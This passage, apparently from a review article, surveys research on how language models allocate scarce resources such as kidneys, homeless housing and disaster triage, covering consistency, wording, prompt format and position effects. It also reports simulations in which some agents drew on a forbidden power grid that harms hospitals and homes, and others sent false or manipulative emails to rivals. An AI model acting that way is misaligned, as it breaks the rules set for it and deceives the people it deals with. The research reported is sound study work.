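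The cases also don't show whether models would favour justice regardless of who was deciding. Of the 357 answers to cases involving justice from the three GPT models that Zhao and colleagues analysed most closely, 324 were for cases in which a committee decided and only six were for cases in which an individual did. Where autonomy was an option, the odds that these models chose it were 5.7 times as high when an individual decided as when a committee did. The models may have learned that committees guard budgets and patients make choices about their own care. The study also had no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether doctors or patients would have chosen justice less often.

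### When agents need the scarce resource themselves

Three simulations compare a small supply with a large one, but their agents (models that take a series of actions towards a goal) seek the resource for themselves, whereas a model that ranks patients for a hospital does not need a bed. Hosseini and Khanna found that having a stake can change a model's decisions. When they repeated a division problem with the model as one of the recipients, all four models answered differently, sometimes favouring themselves and sometimes giving up part of their share, whereas people's answers had not changed significantly. The simulations are therefore only indirect evidence about how scarcity affects allocation to others.

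*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) describes an experiment in which four copies of a model try to survive for 13 turns, each losing one unit of power per turn. They can draw on a shared battery, give each other power, or tap a forbidden grid. The prompt includes a warning that the grid supplies hospitals and homes and that using it harms people. When supply is low, all four can survive if each draws 2.5 units from the battery. When supply is medium or high, they start with enough power to survive without drawing any.

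Five of the 11 models behaved significantly differently as the supply changed. Qwen-2.5-72B tapped the grid an average of 31.3 times per simulation when supply was low and 19.7 times when it was high, so it often broke the rule even when it had no need to. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped the grid at any level of supply. The agents hardly ever gave each other power.

Mohammadi and Yavari used models that are now old, and the differences between models were larger than most of the effects of scarcity. These differences are a reason not to assume that every model reacts to a shortage in the same way.

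### The same demand on a smaller supply

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer models GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3. Four copies of one model act as households that share an energy reserve for 24 rounds. Each copy is instructed to keep its own electricity running. The copies have information that heavy use can reduce the reserve's future capacity, but they have no instruction to preserve it and can't communicate.

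The reserve holds up to 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and starts half full. If it contains S and can hold K, it regrows each round by:

rS(1 − S/K)

Regrowth is fastest when the reserve is half full. The researchers changed only r, the rate of regrowth. The four households together need 11 kWh per round from the reserve after using their own daytime surplus. The table's last column gives the average proportion by which the reserve fell short of half its capacity, where 0 means it never did.

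| Condition | Fastest regrowth per round | Average shortfall across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 13.75 kWh | 0 |
| Supply matches demand | 11.00 kWh | About 0 |
| Scarcity | 10.00 kWh | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| Greater scarcity | 9.17 kWh | 0.39 to 0.58 |

All three models preserved the reserve when it could regrow fast enough and depleted it otherwise. They could have avoided depleting it by switching off less important equipment or contributing more of their daytime surplus. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a single planner could have kept the reserve at or above half its capacity in every condition. Even households that cared only about themselves could have kept it at that level, provided they gave enough weight to later rounds.

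In the first 12 rounds of the most severe condition, the three models requested on average 1.21 times the reserve's fastest possible regrowth. That is about 11.1 kWh per round, almost exactly what the households would have needed from the reserve in any condition. On average, then, the agents seem to have kept requesting their usual amount even though the reserve could no longer sustain it, so these results don't show that scarcity made them greedier. The requests ranged from 1.04 to 1.48 times the fastest regrowth, so individual models may have cut back or asked for more.

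An allocator could fail in the same way without changing its principles. Suppose a model judges requests for a drug one at a time and approves everyone who meets a set standard. If deliveries shrink and the model mistakenly keeps the same standard, the drug will run out sooner.

### Low stock and misleading messages

In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied shortages that arose during competition. In 20 simulated years of trading, agents based on 13 models ran rival vending-machine businesses and sent each other 2,583 emails. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify the emails and checked factual claims against the simulation's records. They counted emails as misaligned if they contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts to fix prices. By this definition, 12.6 per cent of the emails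 were misaligned, and about two-thirds of the misaligned emails contained false claims.

Agents whose stock was in its lowest quarter had 1.58 times the odds of sending a misaligned email (95 per cent confidence interval 1.09 to 2.29), which would raise a rate of 12 per cent to about 18 per cent. The odds ratio was lower when other models classified the emails, at 1.36 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.31 with GPT-5.6-Terra, and both confidence intervals included 1, the value for no effect. When Li and colleagues counted only the emails that all three classifiers labelled misaligned, the odds ratio fell to 1.10. They found no clear link between falling revenue and misaligned emails, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

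Li and colleagues did not assign low stock at random, so agents may have run low at busy or difficult times, when they were more likely to make mistakes anyway. Reasoning summaries were available for 218 misaligned emails. Only 33 of these summaries confirmed a misaligned intent, although the others could have left intentions out. Many of the false claims were about payments that the agent could have checked in its bank records.

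An agent that is short of stock may mislead its rivals to get more, or it may check fewer facts when it has more to deal with. A model that allocates hospital beds has no stock of its own to protect, so it would lack that motive to deceive, but it could still check patients' records less carefully when many requests arrive at once.

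## Comparisons with real waiting lists and case records

Most of the cases so far were invented and differed in only a few facts. In the kidney dilemmas, for example, a model often had to weigh age against drinking and little else. A real case record can contain dozens of facts, many of them irrelevant, and omit others. Real records also show who got the scarce good, so researchers can compare a model's choices with official rules and past decisions.

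### Homeless households in St. Louis

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, used the records of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people who sought housing help in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. Each household had answered 35 to 54 questions on matters such as where they slept, their health and their contact with the police. US homelessness services use a points system called the VI-SPDAT to turn such answers into a vulnerability score. The city's stated aim is to help the most vulnerable first, a form of priority to the worst off.

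The researchers could not send confidential records to a commercial model, so they ran two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, on their own computers. Each prompt described two households. The model had to give one transitional housing, which is long-term and comes with support, and send the other to an emergency shelter. The researchers told the model that transitional housing was scarcer because of budget constraints. Each model judged about 40 per cent of all possible pairs, and the researchers combined its choices into a ranking. They ran the whole procedure twice.

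The table gives Spearman correlations between rankings, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order. The last two rows give one correlation for each run.

| | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, first run and second run | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek, first run and second run | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Llama and the official score | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
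| DeepSeek and the official score | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |

Each model's rankings barely agreed from one run to the next. For Llama, the correlation between runs was 0.13. If the city housed the top tenth of families in Llama's ranking, only about 15 per cent of those housed after the first run would also be housed after the second, assuming that the underlying scores follow bell curves. Drawing lots twice would give 10 per cent. The choice of pairs can't explain much of this inconsistency, because each run compared each family with about 280 others.

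The weak agreement with the official score is less surprising, because the researchers asked the models to base their decisions on need and available resources but did not tell them that the city puts the most vulnerable first. A model that preferred the households most likely to do well in transitional housing would have followed the prompt and still disagreed with the score.

Pokharel and colleagues also looked for the answers that best predicted a household's place in each ranking, and found different ones in each run. Missing information about a single adult's living arrangements moved the person up in one of Llama's two rankings and down in the other. Unanswered questions were often among the strongest predictors. It therefore makes little sense to ask which allocation principle these two models followed, because a principle inferred from a model's rankings must reappear when the same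 model ranks the same people again.

### Agreement with caseworkers

Caseworkers see the official score but can use their own judgment. The researchers tested how well each ranking predicted who received intensive help with housing. They measured how often a randomly chosen recipient ranked above a randomly chosen person who received none. A random ranking would average 50 per cent, which corresponds to a rank-biserial correlation of 0.

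For single adults, the official score ranked the recipient higher 69 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for Llama and 51 or 52 per cent for DeepSeek. For families and young people, neither the models nor the official scores got above 57 per cent. Llama's rankings of single adults were slightly negatively correlated with the official score but still did better than chance, so they may reflect another factor that affects who gets housing.

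Pokharel and colleagues cite earlier work showing that caseworkers sometimes choose a less vulnerable household because it would gain more from intensive help. Placements also depend on which homes are available that day, since even a family with a high score can't move into a flat that is too small for it.

### Simpler cases and predicted risk

The same study included a test closer to the earlier experiments, using ten pairs of St. Louis households that 458 members of the public had already judged. Because the profiles were short and public, the researchers could test eight larger models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model judged each pair ten times.

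When the models had only facts such as income, disability and family size, each gave much the same answer every time it judged the same pair. But across pairs, each model sometimes favoured the more vulnerable household and sometimes the less vulnerable one, as people had done. When the models had only a prediction of whether each household would become homeless again, their choices were far more uniform. Seven of the eight favoured the household with the lower risk, and GPT-3.5 favoured the one with the higher risk.

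Most of the models therefore went against the city's rule once the risk was explicit. Their choices don't necessarily maximise benefit either. If a household's risk is low with or without transitional housing, giving it the place achieves little, while a high-risk household might gain a lot and still end up at medium risk. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah found a related tendency in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*. With both invented and real data, several models that they told to be fair put collective welfare ahead of equal benefits.

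### How pairs become a ranking

A ranking of 698 families covers 243,253 pairs, and a model's choices across those pairs may be inconsistent. The choices are consistent if, for example, the model prefers family A to B, B to C, and A to C. A then has two wins, B has one and C has none, so the order is A, B, C.

Suppose the model prefers household A to B and B to C, but C to A. These preferences form a *cycle*, so each household wins one comparison and no ranking fits all three. If there is only one place, the model prefers another household to whichever one gets it.

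A cycle occurs when a model chooses household A over B, B over C, and C over A. A model that gave every household a fixed score and always chose the one with the higher score could never produce a cycle, because A can't score both above and below C. Cycles can come from inconsistent choices between similar households, or from using different criteria for different pairs. For example, a model might choose A over B because A has more children, B over C because B is sicker, and C over A because C has been homeless longer.

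Pokharel and colleagues turned the choices into a ranking with Rank Centrality, a method related to the Bradley–Terry model that ranked conference papers. It ranks households as if a visitor kept walking from each household to another that the AI model preferred to it. The more time the visitor spends at a household, the higher it ranks. In the first example, the visitor ends up at A, so A ranks first. In the cycle, the visitor spends a third of the time at each household, so all three tie.

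In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) measured how often cycles occur. In any trio without a cycle, exactly one household beats the other two. If there are n households, the model has compared every pair, and household i has sᵢ wins, then:

cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σᵢ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

The first term counts all trios of households, and the second counts the trios in which one household beats both others. If three households have one win each, the formula gives 1 − 0 = 1 cycle. If they have two, one and zero wins, it gives 1 − 1 = 0 cycles.

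The *coefficient of consistency*, ζ, compares this count with the largest possible one:

ζ = 1 − cycles / largest possible number of cycles

In a large pool, at most about a quarter of the trios can be cycles, so ζ is close to 1 − 4r, where r is the share of trios that are cycles. A model that chose at random in every pair would have a ζ of about 0, because two of the eight possible results for a trio are cycles.

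### A second test on the same records

The 2026 study used the St. Louis records again and added 500 patients from a Boston emergency department. It tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In the table, ζ measures consistency within a run, and τ (Kendall's correlation) measures agreement between the rankings from two runs. A τ of 0.9 means 95 per cent of pairs are in the same order in both runs.

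| | Llama, ζ | Llama, τ | DeepSeek, ζ | DeepSeek, τ | Qwen, ζ | Qwen, τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Young people | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Emergency patients | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

About 2 to 5 per cent of trios were cycles. The rankings were also far more stable than in the first study, even though both studies used the same Llama model and the same families. If the city housed the top tenth of families in Llama's ranking, about 87 per cent of those housed after one run would also be housed after the other, compared with 15 per cent in the first study.

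The researchers had rewritten the prompt to make the answers more consistent. They defined vulnerability as the chance that a household would need help again within two years even if it got help now. They asked for a short explanation with each decision and allowed ties. They also stopped asking who should get scarce transitional housing and asked only which household was more vulnerable. Any of these changes could have helped, so the improvement is not evidence that mentioning scarcity made the first rankings unstable. It does show that the first study's results depended on the prompt and don't establish what the model can do with these records.

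A model sometimes named one household as its decision and then argued for the other in its explanation, so the researchers had another model read the whole answer and work out which household the first model favoured.

Qwen had the most cycles of any model family but also the most stable ranking, which is possible because a model can make the same contradictory choices every time. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that practitioners should check both measures, since no model was best on both. That advice is sound, but some of the differences behind it are tiny. For emergency patients, the three values of τ lie between 0.895 and 0.897, and each comes from a single pair of runs.

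The share of cycles stayed roughly constant in random samples of the households. The researchers contrast this with a simulation in which cycles became rarer as the pool grew, because most cycles arose between households ranked close together. They infer that the models' errors do not follow that pattern. But a random trio from a random sample is also a random trio from the whole pool, so the share would stay constant whatever kind of errors the models made.

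The same fact makes the measure cheap to use. A city could have a model compare all 435 pairs among 30 households and count the cycles before paying for tens of thousands of comparisons. More comparisons won't remove the cycles if there are many, but they should help if there are few and the rankings still change from run to run. In a simulation with 30 items, τ between runs rose from about 0.55 when each run used a fifth of the pairs to 1 when each used all of them.

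A stable ranking can still be inaccurate. A model that ranked households alphabetically would produce no cycles and the same ranking every time. Pokharel and colleagues found that fewer cycles went with higher accuracy, but they measured accuracy only in simulations with a known correct order. They acknowledge that their measures can't detect a perfectly consistent bias.

### Fifteen candidates for one kidney

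Researchers at the University of Southern California used US transplant records to give models a choice among more than the usual two patients. For each of 20 donated kidneys, they gave three models 15 candidates who could medically receive it. The models chose a single candidate in one task and ranked all 15 in another. Ranking is closer to practice, because if one patient's doctors turn down a kidney, it goes to the next patient on the list. The records included the date each candidate joined the waiting list and the home states of candidate and donor, so the models had some information about waiting time and distance, which both count under the US rules.

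To compare groups, the researchers used *Borda scoring*, which gives points for each place in a ranking. With three candidates, first place is worth two points, second place one and last place none. Suppose a model ranks Ada, Ben and Cora five times. Three times the order is Ada, Ben, Cora, and twice it is Ben, Cora, Ada.

| | First places | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 3 | 2 + 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 6 |
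| Ben | 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 7 |
| Cora | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |

Ada comes first most often, but Ben has the most points because he is never last. A group can therefore do well when a model chooses one candidate but badly on average Borda score, or the reverse, even if the model's preferences stay the same.

The models' demographic preferences reversed between choosing a single patient and ranking all of them. Borda scoring can't fully explain the reversal, because it remained when the researchers counted only who came first in the full ranking. Both tasks had one kidney to allocate, so changing the response format was enough to change which groups the models favored. A hospital that tested a model in one format could not rely on those results in the other.

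Whether the treatment appeared fair also depended on the measure. Measures of exposure, which reflect how prominent each group's places are on average, suggested fair treatment, but measures based on probability showed that some groups were clustered near the top. There were at most 300 candidates in total, so the results for the smaller ethnic groups are based on few people.

The study did not test whether the models ranked candidates correctly. Pokharel and colleagues point out that it did not compare the models' rankings with an established human system of prioritisation.

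### Past decisions as a benchmark

Such a comparison would have problems too, because who received help depended partly on how much help was available. In St. Louis, more households were in the highest band of the official score than got intensive housing in every group (89 to 68 for single adults, 238 to 116 for families and 231 to 103 for young people), so some highly vulnerable households were bound to miss out. If Ada applies in a week with no vacancies and Ben, who is less vulnerable, applies when a flat is free, the record shows help for Ben and none for Ada. A model that ranks Ada first has made no mistake, but it scores lower because it disagrees with the caseworkers.

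Waiting lists also leave people out. Ashlagi and Roth (2026) report in *Organ Allocation and Transplantation* that the United States had 27,574 kidney transplants in 2025 and more than 500,000 people on dialysis. Many of those people are too ill for a transplant, but others never reach the list. A model that matched every past allocation would have learned nothing about the people who never reached it.

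Even waiting times can reflect past injustice. According to CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado, doctors used to estimate kidney function with a formula that gave Black patients higher results than other patients. Patients had to fall below a set level to earn waiting-list priority, so Black patients qualified later. Mass General Brigham reports that more Black patients received transplants after a national policy corrected their waiting times, although transplant centres varied in how consistently they applied the corrections. A model that followed the old waiting times would have repeated the error even without using race.

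Doctors' decisions on individual offers also affect who receives an organ. MIT describes research in which the odds that doctors accepted an organ were lower for Black candidates than for white ones, by 7 per cent for livers and 20 per cent for lungs. Columbia University's *"List Diving" Skips Top Candidates Awaiting Donor Kidneys* reports that some centres routinely pass over their highest-ranked patient and give the kidney to someone lower down.

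Hospitals now depart from the official order for kidney transplants much more often than they did in 2020. Hooper Lundy (2025), a law firm's summary of a national study, reports 342 transplants outside that order in 2020 (2 per cent of the total) and 2,927 in 2023 (16 per cent). The recipients were more likely to be older, Hispanic and privately insured, and less likely to have been on dialysis. Glasgow (2025) explains that the usual justification is speed, since a kidney that nobody accepts in time goes to waste. Yet the proportion of discarded kidneys rose over the same period. A model that agreed less with the 2023 records than with the 2020 records might be following the official rules more closely than hospitals did.

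Instead of past decisions, researchers could use an official rule as the benchmark, such as the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire used to prioritize homeless people for housing. But critics say it is biased against some groups and oversimplifies people's needs, and many communities have moved away from it. Researchers could also use patients' later health, which would avoid copying past choices, but nobody knows how the people who were refused treatment would have done with it.

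Another possibility is to ask people how much each consideration should count. The US transplant network did this in 2022, when it was planning a new kidney policy. It asked 431 people from the transplant community to compare considerations two at a time, such as waiting time against the efficient placement of kidneys (OPTN, 2022). The network combined the answers into a set of weights, but these differed between groups of participants, so a model could closely match one group's weights and still be wrong according to another's.

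### Use outside research

Some hospitals are interested in using language models for such decisions. DIHI, an innovation institute at Duke University, has announced a project to help surgeons decide whether to accept a kidney for a patient. The system would compare donors with patients on the waiting list and set thresholds for a "go" or "no go". It would also draw on data about kidneys that Duke declined but another hospital transplanted, which is useful because it shows what happened to those kidneys. The description covers only what the system would do and gives no results.

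UHN Research's *AI for Transplant Decision-Making* describes a Canadian project, so far tested on past cases, in which a group of language-model agents simulates the committee that decides which patients join the liver waiting list. Because real committees can be biased and their decisions vary within and between hospitals, the researchers judged the system by whether it identified the patients likely to benefit, not by whether it agreed with past committees. York University reports high accuracy on real registry data. The simulated committee decides who is eligible but doesn't choose between eligible patients when a liver arrives.

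Pilots and routine use may exist, but they are harder to document. Duke's announcement and the Canadian simulation contain no outcome data from live decisions, so they can't show whether patients do better or worse when a model helps decide who gets an organ.

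## Tests that reword or reformat the same allocation

A hospital that adopts a model has to write its own prompt, which will differ from the ones researchers have tested. If small differences in the prompt change who gets a place, the principle revealed by the model's choices depends on the prompt as well as the model, and may not hold at the hospital. To test for this, researchers keep the case the same and change one part of the prompt. Some changes, such as an instruction to follow another ethical theory, give the model a reason to decide differently, while others, such as swapping the order of two patients, do not.

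### Ethical instructions in mass-casualty triage

*TRIAGE* (Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald, 2024) tested six models on 87 patients from materials that medical staff use to train for disasters. In the scenario, a bomb has exploded at a football stadium, and the model must put each patient in one of four categories.

| Category | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Minor (green) | Minor injuries, unlikely to worsen for days | Send the patient elsewhere |
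| Delayed (yellow) | Serious injuries, unlikely to worsen much for several hours | Treat after the most urgent patients |
| Immediate (red) | Needs care within an hour to survive | Treat now |
| Expectant or deceased (black) | Unlikely to survive | Relieve pain only |

*Syn-STARTS* (Hagiwara, Nonaka and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps of START, the triage method for adults. Anyone who can walk is Minor. If a patient isn't breathing, the rescuer opens the airway, and the patient is Immediate if breathing starts and Expectant if it doesn't. Of the others, anyone who takes more than 30 breaths a minute, has poor circulation or can't follow simple commands is Immediate, and the rest are Delayed. START aims to save the most lives, but its designers decided in advance how to do that, so the model only has to apply the rule to each patient separately.

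Kirch and colleagues compared four prompts against one with no extra instructions. One told the model to follow moral duties whatever the outcome, and another told it to maximise overall happiness. The other two were adversarial and cast it as an assistant to a cost-cutting medical organisation or a profit-seeking company. The researchers reported the effects as changes in log-odds, which the table converts into approximate average accuracy, in per cent. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from the first column, which the researchers did not report for Claude 3 Opus.

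| Model | No extra instruction | Moral duty | Overall happiness | Cost-cutting | Profit-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62 | 55* | 54* | 65 | 43* |
| Claude 3 Opus | 63 | 61 | 54 | 56 | 60 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 55* | 58 | 58 | 50* |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 63 | 52* | 54* | 44* | 47* |
| GPT-3.5 | 48 | 36* | 35* | 43 | 38* |

The sixth model, Mistral 7B, did little better than random guessing (25 per cent) with any of the prompts.

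The drop under the "overall happiness" instruction is surprising, because START already tries to do the most good with limited resources. The instruction also asked for kindness and generosity, which may have led models to give some patients more care than START allows. The commercial models did mostly err by giving too much care, while the two open-weight models more often gave too little. Kirch and colleagues consider too little care the worse mistake. That is less clear in a shortage, because a doctor who treats a minor injury immediately keeps someone else waiting.

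The adversarial results are harder to interpret as instability because those prompts told the model to pursue a different goal, so a lower score may just mean that the model followed the instructions.

The researchers also tried three descriptions of the categories, and the models did best with a neutral one that described the patients' injuries. The other two began by stating that there were too few resources to treat everyone at once. They also left out the medical definitions, so the scarcity framing may not be what made the models less accurate. One of them explained that Delayed patients must wait until the severely injured have been helped, but not which injuries counted as Delayed.

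Hagiwara and colleagues later gave the 54 adult cases to a newer model, Claude Opus 4, using the neutral description. It got 66 per cent right and GPT-4 got 72, a difference of about three patients. They then had another model write new cases that contained the facts START requires. On sets with the same mix of categories, Claude Opus 4 scored 92 per cent and GPT-4 scored 85. Many of the mistakes on the original cases may therefore have come from vague descriptions. The researchers did not repeat the ethical or adversarial instructions, so the effect of those instructions on newer models is unknown.

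### Lives saved and lives lost

People tend to choose a sure thing when a question describes what they will save, and to gamble when it describes what they will lose. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) includes a test of this, within a larger study of whether models follow the principles they endorse. A doctor must choose between two treatment programmes for 300 people with a deadly disease. Under the first programme, 100 people "are saved" in one version of the question and 200 "die" in the other. The second programme has a one-in-three chance of saving all 300.

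Gu and colleagues did not report a separate result for this pair, but they did report the gap between how often models endorsed a principle in general and how often they followed it in concrete cases. The gap averaged 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On questions about equality and fairness, it was 20 and 25 points. However, some of the concrete cases changed the stakes as well as the wording. For example, GPT-4.1 would sacrifice one person to save five but not two, which is not a contradiction.

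In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested the two wordings in four scenarios about a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In the outbreak scenario, 600 people are at risk. The safe option is described either as 200 people being saved for certain or as 400 dying for certain. The gamble is a one-in-three chance that everyone survives. In some runs, the model could first read up to four cards with facts such as cost and timing. The table shows how often each model chose the safe option (%) and the gap between the two wordings (percentage points).

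| Model | "Saved" wording | "Lost" wording | Gap | Gap with up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 38 | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 59 | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 70 | 27 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98 | 28 | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83 | 23 | 60 | 66 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84 | 5 | 79 | 32 |

GPT-4.1 always chose the certain rescue under the "saved" wording but usually gambled under the "lost" wording, so testing only one wording would give a misleading picture of its preferences. The cards narrowed the gap between the two wordings in five of the six models. However, most of the facts on the cards counted against the gamble, so they may have pushed the models towards the safe option without making them less sensitive to wording.

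All six models answered without extended reasoning. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a study of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, in which this kind of wording affected conversational models but not reasoning models, so the problem may be much smaller in current reasoning models.

These are choices between programmes, so they don't show whether wording changes which patient a model favours. But a capacity limit can be described in the same two ways. "Three of the ten patients will get a place" and "seven of the ten patients will be turned away" describe the same limit, and a hospital might use either without much thought.

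### New arguments and suggested answers

A prompt can also change the argument while appearing to change only the wording. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three small open-weight models about a library manager who can use limited funds to expand busy branches or spread the money across smaller ones. In one prompt, small rural branches serve people with no alternative, so spending there does more good. In another, an even split would overwhelm the busy branches and reduce total library use. Each prompt ended with the question of whether this was morally correct.

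Llama 3.1 8B called funding the smaller branches morally correct in its first answer. In its second, it accepted that favouring the busy branches might be justifiable. The researchers count this as a contradiction because the first answer treats equal access as an obligation and the second permits an alternative. But the second answer also recommended serving every community, so the two conclusions were not really opposed. The prompts also made different factual claims. Anyone who wants the greatest total benefit should favour small branches if money does more good there, and busy branches if an even split would reduce total use.

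Contradictions were rare in the library case. With the prompts about total benefit, the researchers found one in Llama's three pairs of answers and none in the other two models' answers. With the prompts about duty, they found none. The study's highest average contradiction rate, 78 per cent, comes from a case about lying to a mother with dementia.

A suggested answer in the prompt can also affect the decision. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.4, decide how many tokens, from 0 to 30, to take from a resource shared by four players. Some prompts included a pre-filled number that the model could change.

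On average, models were more likely to choose a number when it was pre-filled. This held for every value tested, even 26, which the researchers chose because there is no selfish or group-minded reason to pick it. Wording that stressed the freedom to choose weakened the effect, and the same model could follow the suggestion under one wording and nearly ignore it under another. The models were taking tokens for themselves, without extended reasoning, but a hospital form with "approve" already selected might have a similar effect.

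### Where the instructions go and when the answer comes

The *protocol* is the way a researcher asks for a decision, including the format of the answer and the position of the instructions. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested how the protocol influences four models' judgments, using posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The models had to decide whether the narrator, the other person, both or neither was at fault, or ask for more information.

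In the standard protocol, the model gave its verdict and then an explanation. A second protocol reversed this order. A third moved the instructions into the system message, a separate part of the prompt that developers use to set a model's general behaviour. A fourth gave the model only the post and let it answer freely. The table shows how often each protocol's verdict on 100 unaltered posts differed from the standard protocol's. The last column shows how often three runs of the standard protocol disagreed on the full set of posts.

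| Model | Explanation first | Instructions in system message | Free answer | Same protocol repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 53% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 51% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30% | 21% | 69% | 10% |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when the protocol stayed the same, but it was also the most sensitive to where the instructions appeared. Running the same prompt several times is therefore not enough to show that a model's judgment is stable.

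In a larger sample that included reworded posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that structured protocols agreed in 67.6 per cent of cases, but that only 35.7 per cent of verdicts matched across three protocols. The lower figure must include the free answers, because if each pair of three structured protocols agreed 67.6 per cent of the time, all three would match in at least 51 per cent of cases. Another model sorted the free answers into the five verdicts and agreed with human raters only about half the time, so some of the apparent changes are probably sorting errors. Across the three structured protocols alone, 35.2 per cent of verdicts on the unaltered posts changed.

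The percentages don't apply to allocation decisions. The posts involve no scarce good or capacity limit, and blame is often open to dispute. The researchers also chose equal numbers of posts for four kinds of verdict, which gave more weight to unstable verdicts. A choice between two patients with very different prospects could be much more stable.

But allocation prompts have the same features that van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed. A hospital has to decide where to put the instructions in its prompt and whether to ask for reasons before the decision. Such choices matter in allocation too, since asking models to rank all the kidney candidates instead of choosing one reversed their demographic preferences. Extended reasoning may not solve the problem, since four reasoning models still changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts on the forum posts.

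### How averaging hides a position effect

Researchers who ask a model to choose between two patients often present each pair in both orders and average the results. This stops a position effect from favouring either patient overall, but it can also hide the effect. Suppose four models choose between Ada and Ben 40 times, with Ada listed first in half of the prompts.

| Model | Chooses Ada when she is first | Chooses Ada when she is second | Average |
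|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first patient | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 50% |
| Picks at random | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Leans towards Ada and the first patient | 20 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 70% |
| Leans towards Ada only | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 70% |

The first and second models have the same average, as do the third and fourth. A researcher who reported only the averages might conclude that the first model treats Ada and Ben as equals, when its choices depend only on their order.

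Averaging results across both label orders can hide a model's bias towards one letter. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas about conflicting values, including eight workplace trade-offs, and required a one-letter answer. In one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 runs with the original labels and all 20 with the labels swapped, so it chose each option exactly half the time. In the same dilemma, Claude Fable 5 chose the same option 93 per cent of the time, changing its letter when the labels were swapped.

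Won and colleagues recommend counting how often a model's most common letter stays the same when the labels are swapped, and reporting this count alongside the average. The letter stayed the same in all 18 dilemmas for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 11 for Claude Opus 4.8 and nine for Claude Sonnet 5. A model that picked letters at random would have the same most common letter in about a third of dilemmas, so a low count is not evidence of a position effect, and even Claude Sonnet 5's nine could be due to chance.

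The problem also depended on how the researchers accessed the model. Claude Opus 4.8 kept the same letter in 61 per cent of dilemmas when they used Anthropic's subscription software, 39 per cent when they connected to the model directly, and 22 per cent when they also turned on extended reasoning. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a direct connection with reasoning cut the share from 100 to 22 per cent. A hospital that turned off reasoning to save money could therefore get decisions based on position from a model that had seemed in tests to weigh the options.

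These dilemmas were not about allocation, but GPT-5's preference for the first-listed patient shows that position effects occur in allocation too. A hospital could ask the model about each pair of patients in both orders, treat conflicting answers as a tie, and let a lottery or a doctor settle it.

### Judging patients alone and side by side

Psychologists have found that people sometimes rate one option higher when they see each alone but choose the other when they see both together. Suppose a reviewer scores patients in the care programme from 0 to 100. Dev has 24.5 expected life-years and an illness caused by heavy drinking, while Ben has 18.0 and no such history. A reviewer who saw each patient alone would find it hard to tell whether 24.5 years is high or low, but easy to hold Dev's drinking against him, and might give Dev 60 and Ben 70. If the reviewer saw both together, Dev's advantage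 in life-years would be obvious, and the reviewer might choose him.

A brief search found no study that tests language models for such reversals in allocation. The closest evidence is the peer-review experiment in which GPT-4o mini selected different papers when comparing pairs than when scoring each paper alone. The researchers did not check how often the higher-scoring paper in a pair lost the direct comparison, and many of the scores were tied.

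Such reversals would make the effect of scarcity harder to measure, because a hospital that loses places often has to switch from judging patients separately to comparing them. If its model then favours different patients, the cause could be the shortage or the comparison.

### An illustrative experiment with 12 conditions

The following design is an illustration, not a study that anyone has carried out. A researcher assembles many pools of ten patients and asks a model to give each patient a score and a yes-or-no decision. The prompts vary in three ways:

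- **Limit:** the programme has no limit, ten places (a non-binding limit) or three places (a binding limit).
- **Judgment:** the model sees one patient at a time, or sees all ten and ranks them.
- **Wording:** the prompt is plain, or adds that care of this kind is desperately scarce across the country.

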